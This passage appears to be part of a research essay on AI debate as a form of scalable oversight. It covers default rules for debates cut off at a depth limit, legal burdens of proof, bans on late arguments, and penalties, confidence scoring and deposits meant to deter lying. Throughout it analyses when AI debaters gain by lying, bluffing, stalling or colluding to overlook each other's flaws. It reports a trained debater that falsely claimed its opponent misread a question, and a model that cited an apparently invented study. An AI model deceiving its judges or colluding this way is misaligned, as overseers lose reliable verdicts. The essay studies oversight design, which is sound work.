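A more systematic version ranks all possible arguments at random, with silence last, and the higher-ranked one wins. If the right side has 10,000 arguments and the wrong side has 100, the wrong side has the top-ranked one once in 101 times. In the politician's example, this method would pick the wrong economist about 0.2% of the time. If each economist also knows which cases the other can use, a more elaborate rule is right at least 99.99% of the time. But that rule has to cover about 65 million possible choices by each side, so nobody could write it out by hand.

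These methods work because the correct side has more valid arguments, so they don't help a judge when both sides have equally many. In the dispute over primes, Alice and Bob can each state a count for every block, so ranking their statements at random would be no better than a coin toss. These methods might help with questions that rest on a large body of evidence, where a truncated debate could end with each side producing sources that meet an arbitrary test.

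Heckett and Conitzer also show that a judge can sometimes do better by leaving part of the verdict to chance. In one constructed example, every rule that always names a winner is wrong at least 5.6% of the time, while a rule that sometimes tosses a coin is wrong 5% of the time. So when debaters respond to the rule, tossing a coin can beat every rule that always names a winner, which it did not do in the table of 100 debates. The gain is small, though, and it doesn't show that designers should settle truncated debates by chance.

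Finding the best rule can be very hard. Heckett and Conitzer prove that even deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, so a fast method for all cases is unlikely to exist. They can convert a debate of several rounds into their framework, but the judge may not be able to enforce the resulting rule. The judge sees only what the debaters did, and the ideal rule might depend on what they would have done if the debate had gone differently. For example, if a debate ends after round four, the judge can't tell whether a debater had a good reply ready for round five.

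### Burden of proof

Courts face the same question whenever the evidence leaves them in doubt. Prakken and Sartor, in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, distinguish three burdens that lawyers often confuse:

- The burden of persuasion determines who loses an issue if the court is still in doubt at the end.
- The burden of production determines who has to offer some evidence before the court will consider the issue.
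- The tactical burden falls on whoever would probably lose if nobody said anything more. It can move back and forth many times.

A default rule for debate assigns the burden of persuasion. Courts assign this burden separately for each issue in a case. If a plaintiff claims to have a contract with the defendant, for example, the plaintiff has to prove that there was an offer and that the defendant accepted it. If the defendant claims to have been insane at the time, the defendant has to prove that, and loses on that issue if the evidence is evenly balanced.

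Debate designers could reject claims left unresolved at the depth limit when acting on a false answer would be dangerous, and accept them when it would do little harm. Criminal courts similarly accept more wrongful acquittals to avoid wrongful convictions, which they treat as worse. In a murder case, a defendant who pleads self-defence has to produce some evidence of it, but the prosecution then has to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

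*The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) sets the burden of proof separately for each premise of an argument. An ordinary premise always needs support. An assumption holds until someone questions it, and then it needs support. An exception, which would defeat the argument, counts only if someone provides evidence for it.

Whether a premise is treated as ordinary, as an assumption or as an exception can decide a truncated debate. In the earlier dispute over a change to a program's code, the coder cites a library's documentation, and the reviewer knows that the live system runs a different version. With a depth limit of two, the reviewer has no turn left to point this out. If the documentation's relevance is an ordinary premise, the coder loses unless they show that it describes the right version. If its relevance is an assumption, it holds because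 nobody has questioned it, and the coder wins. The coder also wins if a different version counts as an exception. If the reviewer had time for one short question but not for evidence, the coder would lose under the rule for assumptions but still win under the rule for exceptions.

Gordon and colleagues explain that argumentation theorists disagree about whether asking a critical question is enough to shift the burden back to the person who made the argument, or whether the questioner must first offer some evidence. Letting questions alone shift the burden would be risky in a debate where unresolved claims are rejected, because an objector could keep asking "why?" until the rounds ran out. Requiring evidence makes stalling harder. If Bob has to give his own count for each disputed block of numbers, he can't dispute the true total without making false claims, which later rounds may expose.

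The judge also needs a rule for claims that the opponent didn't answer. According to Gordon and colleagues, a plaintiff in a Dutch civil case has to give evidence for a claim about a contract, but the court must accept any factual claim that the defendant doesn't question. This is reasonable when the defendant has had a chance to respond. At a known depth limit, the opponent's silence may mean only that there are no turns left, so a designer who borrows this rule should apply it only to claims that the opponent had a turn to answer.

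Borrowing the burden of persuasion raises a similar difficulty. A court applies the burden after both sides have presented their evidence, but a depth limit can end a debate while the most important evidence is still to come. In debate, the burden would therefore more often decide cases in which the losing side had a good answer. Macagno and Walton describe legal presumptions as practical devices for moving on when the evidence is insufficient, and a debate verdict reached by default deserves the same caution. Designers could record which answers won by default and avoid treating them as established when they use debate results elsewhere.

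Some critics think such rules damage public argument. *Burdens of Persuasion and Proof in Everyday Argumentation* (2010) reports that Gaskins sees a growing habit of saying "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong." A debater trained under a rule that lets unresolved claims stand would have a strong reason to argue this way.

### Banning new arguments at the end

Courts and debating contests also try to prevent last-minute surprises directly. In an appeal, the side challenging a lower court's decision files an opening brief, the other side responds, and the challenger may file a reply. In *United Grand Corp. v. Malibu Hillbillies* (2019), which the legal research company Alexi quotes, a California appeals court said it doesn't ordinarily consider issues first raised in the reply, because the other side has no chance to answer them. The reply may still elaborate on earlier points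 or rebut the response.

The Court of Appeals of Wisconsin (2021) applied a similar rule in a dispute over a deed. In his main brief, one party relied on one paragraph of a document and ignored the paragraph after it. He discussed that paragraph in his reply brief, but the court held that this was too late. It called holding back an argument in this way "inherently unfair".

School and university debating contests have similar rules. Under the World Schools Debating Championships (WSDC) *Rules* (2007), each team has three main speeches and one short reply speech, and the side proposing the motion speaks last. WSDC guidance allows a completely new argument in a team's third speech only if the team's first speaker announced it. Some other contests ban new arguments from the final speeches but let a team answer points that its opponents raised late. Debaters in those contests can interrupt to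 report a violation.

A ban like this would prevent the simplest form of endgame exploitation, in which a debater saves a bold new claim for the last turn. Requiring debaters to announce their main arguments at the start would also help, because the opponent would have time to attack them. This requirement resembles precommitment in the 2018 image game, where a liar who had to name one wrong digit in advance gained much less from moving last.

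The ban is harder to apply to recursive debate because every round produces new subclaims. In the fourth round of the debate about primes, Alice states how many primes are in each half of a range. The figures are new, but they elaborate on a total she gave earlier, so the California rule would allow them. If designers banned them, round three would be the last useful round, and the debate would end with a dispute over 128 numbers instead of 64.

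Even a strict ban leaves the final rebuttal unanswered. Suppose the reviewer gets to say that the live system uses a different version of the library, and the coder, who has the last word, replies that the function behaves identically in both versions. The ban allows this reply because it responds directly to the reviewer's point. If the reply is false, the reviewer can't say so, and the judge may have no way of checking. The debater that Kenton and colleagues trained to criticise solutions bluffed similarly, falsely claiming that the other side had misread the question.

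Designers could also require the final rebuttal to rest on evidence the judge can check. The coder would then have to point to a passage in the release notes saying the function hadn't changed, and the judge could look it up. This would expose an invented passage, but the coder could still quote a real one that is misleading out of context. An honest coder might also need another round to explain why the two versions behave alike. With no round left, the judge would have to ignore a true rebuttal, and the default rule would decide the debate.

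## Penalties for claims left unresolved

A default rule determines who wins when a claim is unresolved at the depth limit. Designers can separately set a penalty that lowers a debater's score for each unresolved claim. Suppose a debate stops while Alice and Bob still disagree about the primes in a block of 64 numbers. If claims stand by default, Alice wins and scores 1. With a penalty of 0.3, she still wins but scores only 0.7, so she has some reason to prefer claims she can settle in time. Heckett and Conitzer assume that each debater cares only about being chosen as the winner, so their theory doesn't accommodate such penalties.

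Designers could charge the debater who made the claim, charge both debaters, or ask debaters how confident they are in each claim and score them on that. Existing systems vary widely in how they treat claims that nobody has settled:

- In one version of their game, Kenton and colleagues showed the judge only Alice's solution. They told the judge to mark it incorrect if it relied on an advanced result without a full proof, and warned that Alice might cite results that don't exist. One unproved claim could therefore cost her everything.
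- *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) proposes taking one mark off an AI system for each claim without traceable evidence, up to 10% of the marks available. If 50 marks are available, the sixth unsupported claim costs nothing extra.
- In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), one model sets a question, another answers it, and they may dispute the result. If human adjudicators can't resolve the dispute, the researchers drop it and neither model pays. A model that expected to lose would gain by making the dispute impossible to settle.

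### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a lie raises a debater's score by g if it escapes and lowers it by c if the opponent exposes it, both compared with telling the truth. If the chance of exposure is π, the lie is worth (1 − π)g − πc on average. It doesn't pay if

c ≥ g(1 − π)/π.

In a debate with a 10% chance of stopping after each round, the cost has to rise steeply with the depth of the lie:

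| Depth of the lie | Chance of exposure | Cost needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 0.4 times the gain |
| 10 | 35% | 1.9 times the gain |
| 20 | 12% | 7.2 times the gain |
| 63 | 0.1% | about 760 times the gain |

These penalties apply to lies that the opponent exposes. A penalty on unresolved claims instead reduces what a liar gains by escaping. If a liar loses as much when exposed as they gain by escaping (c = g), an extra penalty of 0.46g on unresolved claims is enough to deter the lie ten rounds deep, and 0.86g is enough for the one twenty rounds deep. The penalty never has to be larger than g, but it applies to honest debaters too, so it discourages deep claims whether or not they are true. With a limit of four halvings, Alice would receive the same penalty for truthfully saying that there are 172 primes up to 1,024 as for saying 173.

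A penalty for exposed lies also falls on honest debaters if the judge sometimes mistakes a true claim for a lie. Suppose this happens with probability b, and a true claim also gains g when the judge accepts it. An honest debater will then make the claim only if the penalty c is at most g(1 − b)/b. A penalty can therefore deter lies without deterring true claims only if b is no larger than π, the probability that a lie is exposed. The size of the penalty doesn't affect this limit, which is about 12% for lies twenty rounds deep and about 0.13% for lies 63 rounds deep.

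AI judges may be far less accurate than that. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), a jury of AI models was unanimous in only 38.3% of the 60 debates it judged. The researchers had no correct answers to compare the verdicts with, so the disagreement doesn't give an error rate, but it makes one as low as 0.13% hard to believe.

Rare penalties are also hard to learn from. A model with a 12% chance of exposure will get through ten debates without a penalty about 27% of the time, and training will have rewarded the lie in all ten. If the lie were 63 rounds deep, the model would be penalized about once in 760 debates.

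Designers could instead try to expose more lies. If experts later settled a random tenth of all unresolved claims, a lie that would otherwise always escape would have a 10% chance of exposure, and a penalty of nine times the gain would deter it. Designers would also need to estimate π. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing a small sample of questions with known answers to find out whether the critic spots errors better than the judge does. Designers could use the same sample to estimate how often debaters expose a lie before the limit.

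Another way to raise π is to question the same model repeatedly. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that restores a model to an earlier saved state before asking each new question, so the model can't adapt its answer to the other questions. If each question independently had a one in four chance of exposing a lie, five questions would expose it 76% of the time, and the necessary penalty would fall from 3g to about 0.3g. The paper's guarantee covers only a single model without an opponent, and only computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the judgments behind it change. It also fails if the model can keep notes somewhere that the checker doesn't rewind.

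### Why losing is not a large enough penalty

In a plain game, the winner scores 1 and the loser 0. Suppose a debater who argues honestly would win with probability v. A lie wins the debate if the opponent fails to expose it and loses the debate otherwise, so compared with arguing honestly, the debater gains 1 − v or loses v. The debater therefore does better by lying whenever the probability that the lie goes unexposed is greater than v. If the opponent exposes 35% of lies, honesty is the better choice only if it wins more than 65% of the time. If the opponent exposes 12%, honesty has to win more than 88% of the time.

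A debater who is almost certain to lose anyway has almost nothing more to lose by being exposed. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the debater's incentives, because the potential gain and the potential loss grow by the same factor.

To impose a heavier penalty, designers need a score lower than an ordinary loss. They can keep the game zero-sum by giving the points the liar loses to the other debater, but this rewards Bob for making Alice's true claims look like lies. If nobody receives those points, each penalty lowers the debaters' combined score, so they share an interest in keeping lies hidden.

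This shared interest grows when the same models debate many times. Irving and colleagues note that in a repeated zero-sum game, a player can do just as well by treating each game separately, so debaters gain nothing by exchanging favours across debates. Once penalties can change the debaters' combined reward, Alice may do better by overlooking flaws in Bob's arguments today if he overlooks flaws in hers tomorrow. Irving and colleagues had the same worry about rewarding both debaters for acting honestly, because without an independent definition of honesty, the designers could reward them for telling lies that are consistent with each other.

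Zero-sum scoring has a disadvantage too, which Demski describes in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. Researchers might want to penalize an intention to mislead directly, if they had a tool that could detect it inside a model. But in ordinary debate, Demski expects the second speaker to need a plausible lie whenever the first speaker has given the best answer, so penalizing every such lie could stop training from making progress. This kind of penalty would work better with Demski's own scores of +1 and −2, which allow both debaters to be honest.

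### Charging both debaters

Penalizing both debaters for an inconclusive debate would discourage stalling, but Vojtěch Kovařík, one of the researchers behind the feature debate model, argued in 2020 that it would also discourage honest objections. In his example, quoted in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% chance of confusing the judge. Kovařík says the debater should speak up if confusion leads to a draw, but stay silent if it means both debaters lose.

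One way to fill in the numbers is to suppose that the debater has an even chance of winning before speaking, and a 55% chance afterwards provided that the judge isn't confused. A win scores 1 and a loss −1. Silence is then worth 0. Speaking leads to a win 49.5% of the time, a loss 40.5% of the time and confusion 10% of the time:

- If confusion is a draw worth 0, speaking is worth +0.09.
- If confusion is a loss for both, speaking is worth −0.01.

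With the penalty, a debater speaks up only if its chance of winning was already below 45%. Debaters who are level or ahead therefore stay silent, including honest ones who have found a real flaw.

In this example, the debater still gains by pointing out the flaw if each side's penalty for confusion is below 0.9. But if pointing it out raised the chance of winning by only one percentage point, any penalty above 0.18 would make the debater better off staying silent. It is most important for debaters to raise flaws that are hard to explain, and even a moderate penalty could deter them from doing so.

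Demski accepted Kovařík's point about inconclusive debates. If the penalty keeps debaters silent about difficult flaws, it could also make them worse at debating over time. Demski notes that debates ending in an early concession provide little training in answering dishonest objections. If a designer later removed the penalty, the models might have lost the ability to explain difficult flaws.

The number of unresolved claims also depends on the judge. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, had AI models argue about free will in front of an AI judge, which scored both sides and called an exchange unresolved if the scores were too close. The judge left 7.8% of exchanges unresolved when it considered only logic, 11.8% when it weighed logic and ethics together, and 73.2% when it considered only ethics. The last figure was so high because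 most of the disputes had no ethical content to assess. If a designer set the penalty using the logic-only judge, it would apply more than nine times as often under the ethics-only judge, even though the models were arguing about the same question.

### Charging the claimant

Penalizing only the debater who made the claim leaves the opponent free to object, but the opponent can abuse this. Suppose a coder makes five true claims about a program in the first round, and the reviewer waits until the last round to dispute all five. The coder has no time to defend them and loses 0.3 points for each, 1.5 in total. If the reviewer receives those points, disputing true claims at the last moment is worth more than winning the debate.

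The judging instructions in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* tell the judge to discount a reply in the final speech to an argument from early in the debate, and to treat arguments that a debater never answers as conceded. A designer could likewise ignore late objections when deciding whom to penalize. But if the coder makes a false claim in the second-last round, an honest objection can only come at the end. The rule therefore needs to account for how long the objector waited after the claim. Claimants would be penalized for claims made too late to test, and objectors would get no credit for objections they could have raised earlier.

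A debater who objects promptly may still have to wait, because recursive debate examines only one claim per round. Under OpenAI's 2019 rules, both debaters raise their objections in the same round as the arguments, so designers can at least see who objected in time. This could encourage debaters to object to everything. The security benchmark handles a similar problem by giving each AI system a budget of claims and deducting marks if it submits far too many. Elasky and colleagues favour selective pressure on claims that the judge can check, rather than "maximal adversarial pressure." A small penalty for each failed objection would push debaters in that direction, but it would also discourage some of the uncertain objections that Kovařík wanted to protect.

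### Graded scores

Irving and colleagues noticed that a losing debater gains from making the result less predictable. A Go player who is behind may start a large fight, which worsens the expected final score but improves the chance of a win. A losing debater may take a similar gamble by making a misleading claim. Gambling isn't always bad, since the debater might instead look for a subtle argument that turns out to be important.

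One proposal is for the judge to give Alice any score from −1 to 1 and Bob the negative of that score. Suppose Alice is behind and would score −0.4 by arguing honestly. A wild claim would give her a 25% chance of scoring 0.2 and a 75% chance of scoring −0.9. In a win-or-lose game, she should make the claim, because a 25% chance of winning is better than none. With graded scores, the claim would score −0.625 on average, which is worse than −0.4, so she should argue honestly.

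Graded scores can also deter lies without making the game less adversarial, because the judge can reduce the gain from a lie instead of increasing the penalty. Suppose an unresolved claim moves the score by only 0.1, while an exposed lie sends it to −1. A debater at 0 then loses ten times as much if a lie is exposed as it gains if the lie goes unresolved, which deters any lie with at least a one in eleven chance of exposure, including the one twenty rounds deep. A debater already at −0.9 would lose only as much as it could gain, so the scoring deters only lies with at least an even chance of exposure.

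This requires more information from the judge, and Irving and colleagues said it was unclear how to ask people for such scores. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight verdicts, which gives a graded result. But the average measures how often the judge sided with each debater, so a barely convincing lie that wins all eight verdicts scores as highly as a proof.

Irving and colleagues also considered using a new pair of agents at each step and scoring each pair separately. The agent that speaks seventh would then have no reason to defend a lie told by the agent that spoke second. But the judge would have to decide whether a statement in the middle of a debate was good, which can be much harder than judging the whole debate.

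### Scoring stated confidence

If debaters state a probability for each claim, a designer can penalize overconfidence instead of uncertainty. A common method subtracts the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose a debater is 60% sure that a library's documentation applies to the live system. The debater loses the fewest points on average by reporting 60%, which loses 0.24, compared with 0.40 for reporting 100%.

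*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* uses a zero-sum version of this idea, in which Alice bets on whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If Bob says 90% and Alice says this is too high, she wins 0.9 times the stake if the claim is false and loses 0.1 times the stake if it is true. If 90% was accurate, she gains nothing on average.

Someone has to settle a claim before its probability can be scored. In prover-estimator debate, a human settles only the last claim. With three levels and stakes that grow fourfold each round, the last claim carries about 75% of the total stake, so a debate that stops one round early loses most of its penalty for false probabilities.

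Designers would probably need to train models to report their confidence accurately. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* found that models were overconfident even when debating copies of themselves, where each side's chance of winning is exactly 50%.

The rules must also avoid punishing a debater for admitting doubt. In one debate that Giovannelli and Kent describe, the challenger asked how a model could rule out free will when the unexplained part of its brain data might be measurement error. The model replied that the question was unresolved and needed further research. The judge was instructed to count this as a concession, so the model lost the exchange. In another debate, a model answered a similar question by citing a study by "Doe et al. (2024)", a name that looks invented, and the judge called the exchange unresolved. Giovannelli and Kent didn't train the models on these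 verdicts, but training on them would teach a model to bluff. Under a scoring rule based on confidence, the model that admitted doubt could have stated a probability near 50% and lost only a little.

### Deposits in dispute games

Optimism's dispute games, which settle challenges to a rollup's results, use real money as a penalty. A player puts down a deposit with each claim. If someone successfully counters the claim, they get the deposit. Otherwise, the claimant gets it back. Because a counterclaim needs its own deposit, players can't dispute true claims for free. Deposits get larger as the dispute gets deeper.

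The deposits can be small compared with what a thief might steal because a false claim is very likely to fail. Under the formula, a false claim worth $100 million requires a penalty of about $1 million if honest challengers defeat 99% of such claims, and about $10,000 if they defeat 99.99%. The deposits therefore serve mainly to discourage frivolous claims and to help pay challengers for their work.

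A debate that stops early never reaches the final instruction that would show who should lose the deposit. Suppose Alice stakes five points on 172 primes and Bob stakes five on 173, and the debate stops with 64 numbers in dispute. If the judge guesses, each of them loses five points half the time. On average, the honest debater still does no better than the liar, and the deposits only make their scores vary more. If both get their deposits back instead, a liar who can keep the dispute going until the limit risks nothing.

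Deposits therefore suit disputes over computations and formal proofs, where the designers can set a depth limit that lets the debate reach a step a machine can check. If the limit is too shallow, the default rule determines who loses the deposit, and a larger deposit means a wrongly penalized debater loses more.
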